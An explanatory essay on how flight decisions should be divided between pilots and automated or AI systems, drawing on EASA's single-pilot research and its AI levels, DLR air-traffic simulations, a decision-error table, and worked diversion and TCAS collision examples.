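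Developers of automated flight disagree about how much to automate. Merlin Labs' system flies a small Cessna and answers a mock controller by radio. The company's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error causes 80% of accidents, but that fully pilotless passenger flights are far away. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it depends on how investigators count errors and omits the accidents that crews prevent. Kairós Aeroespacial's more modest product organises information and compares options for a crew. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes the company's promise that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

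Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about flying airliners with fewer pilots. They have proposed that one pilot could fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps, and some envisage a single pilot for the whole flight. A research consortium studied both ideas for the agency. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate that having one pilot fly alone in cruise is as safe as flying with two.

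There were three main concerns about having one pilot fly while the other rests: detecting that the lone pilot is ill or asleep, checking the lone pilot's decisions, and the resting pilot's grogginess after waking, which can last up to 35 minutes. In a simulator, one lone pilot made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. Nobody corrected it until the other pilot came back and they worked through the FORDEC checklist together. This is a single case, but a second pilot is there to catch such errors.

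The companion *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a small aircraft whose pilot fainted briefly and then landed might never enter accident data. It is still strong evidence for having a person or machine able to take over.

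The companion report also points out that an aircraft without a second pilot must be able to fly itself almost completely, in case its only pilot collapses. The pilot would then be there mainly to make decisions no one had foreseen, after hours of monitoring that could leave him bored and unprepared.

EASA accepted the consortium's finding for current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before going further. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, that technology includes systems to manage workload and monitor the pilot's health. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots' representatives welcome the finding but acknowledge that it is "not a final verdict".

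EASA (2026) uses four levels for artificial intelligence in general, which it set out in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Level 0 systems process information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decision. At Level 2, which EASA calls "human-AI teaming", the system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. EASA divides this level into cooperation, where the system carries out agreed tasks towards the person's goal, and collaboration, where the two share a goal and can redivide the work as they go. Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human involvement.

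EASA's first proposed rules on AI, published in November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent.

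The agency warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. That question would have exposed the weakness in Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, which the levels would have missed because they describe who oversees a system but not how long that person has to act.

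The German Aerospace Center's LOKI project tested something close to Level 2 in air traffic control. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, its digital controller does some tasks itself and agrees with the human controller on who does what. In simulations, teams of human and digital controllers handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector.

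This result is promising for capacity, but it also makes a failure more serious. Suppose one controller is allowed to handle 16 aircraft and the team handles 20. If the digital controller stops working, the human has four aircraft more than the limit and may not have been following those the machine was managing. Unless the sector could reduce traffic quickly, the human could not really take over.

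### Matching the division to the error

The cases suggest four questions about any decision: how much time there is, whether the right answer is clear, how good the machine's data are, and how much harm a wrong intervention would do. The table applies them to the kinds of decision error that Orasanu and Martin distinguished. Failures to apply a rule have two rows because they need different treatment when only seconds remain. The row on collisions is based on evidence from real flights, while the others are based mostly on small simulator studies and judgement.

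| Decision error | Time available | Is the right answer clear? | Machine's data | Cost of a wrong intervention | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread cue, such as an oil leak taken for a faulty gauge | Minutes | Yes, once someone finds the fault | Good if separate sensors agree | High if it shuts down a healthy engine | Machine shows trends and conflicts; crew diagnoses |
| Underrated risk, such as a storm near the approach | Minutes | Often not | Fair | Low for a warning, higher for a forced diversion | Machine estimates the risk of each option; crew decides |
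| Misjudged time, such as battery life | Minutes | Yes, within a margin | Good for fuel and batteries, fair for weather | Low | Machine calculates the deadline; crew plans around it |
| Rule not applied, such as continuing an unstabilised approach | Up to a minute | Yes | Good | Usually low: another approach | Machine calls for a go-around; crew flies it unless it has a specific reason not to |
| Rule not applied with a collision imminent | Seconds | Nearly always | Good if cross-checked | Low if the manoeuvre is brief | Machine chooses and, where proven, flies the manoeuvre; crew can stop it |
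| Poor choice among options, such as a diversion airport | Minutes to an hour | No | Incomplete | High | Machine lists options and missing facts; crew chooses |
| No ready option, such as a jammed control | Varies | No | Poor, because designers didn't foresee it | High | Crew decides; machine reduces other work and helps to test ideas |

A pilot may have too little time to help, but that does not make the machine's decision right. MCAS acted within seconds on poor data, and a mistake could destroy the aircraft. When time is short and the data are poor, neither the pilot nor the machine can safely have the final say, so the designer has to add a sensor, limit what the machine can do, or warn the crew sooner.

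The table also assumes that the crew can decide. If nobody in the cockpit is conscious, the machine should make even the choices in the last two rows, because a mediocre diversion is better than none.

### A diversion

The captain circling in fog has 50 minutes of fuel above his reserve, so he must leave within 15 minutes to reach his planned alternate, 35 minutes away. If there were also a smaller airport 25 minutes away, he could wait up to 25 minutes before leaving for it. A machine with good fuel data can show both deadlines, so the crew has little reason to work them out by hand.

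The captain, however, should choose between the airports. Other flights are diverting too, and the machine has no data on parking space. The smaller airport may be full, while the larger one has engineers and onward flights. If the machine turned the aircraft towards the nearer airport by itself, it could repeat the mistake that pilots made at Hanover. It should list both airports and show that it has no traffic data. The captain has time to ask the dispatcher, who says that the smaller airport is filling up.

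After 12 minutes the fog has not lifted, and three minutes remain before the larger airport is out of reach. The machine should now alert both pilots. It still should not divert for them, because the captain may have just heard that the fog is clearing, and he can use the smaller airport if it will accept him. But he has to leave now to keep the larger one available. The choice was open at first, but it is now governed by a rule with a deadline, and the machine can make its alerts more insistent as that deadline approaches.

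### An imminent collision

Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from collision. TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Its tracking data are good and the manoeuvre is brief, so this case falls in the row where the machine chooses.

Each aircraft takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, and moves about 39 feet while it does so. If both pilots respond after five seconds, each aircraft moves:

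39 + 25 × (25 − 5 − 3.1) ≈ 460 feet

The two aircraft pass about 920 feet apart. If both crews spend ten seconds deciding whether to believe the command, each moves only about 335 feet and the gap shrinks to 670 feet. If one crew descends as commanded and the other descends on a controller's instruction, both move 460 feet in the same direction and the gap is zero.

A pilot who chooses for himself can therefore do worse than one who obeys a slightly imperfect command, because the other crew is relying on him to obey. An autopilot that responds in two seconds would widen the gap to about 1,070 feet. The crew should still be able to disconnect it, because TCAS doesn't account for everything. If the stall warning sounds during the climb, for example, the pilots must deal with the stall first. They need to learn those few exceptions beforehand, because 25 seconds is too short to work them out.
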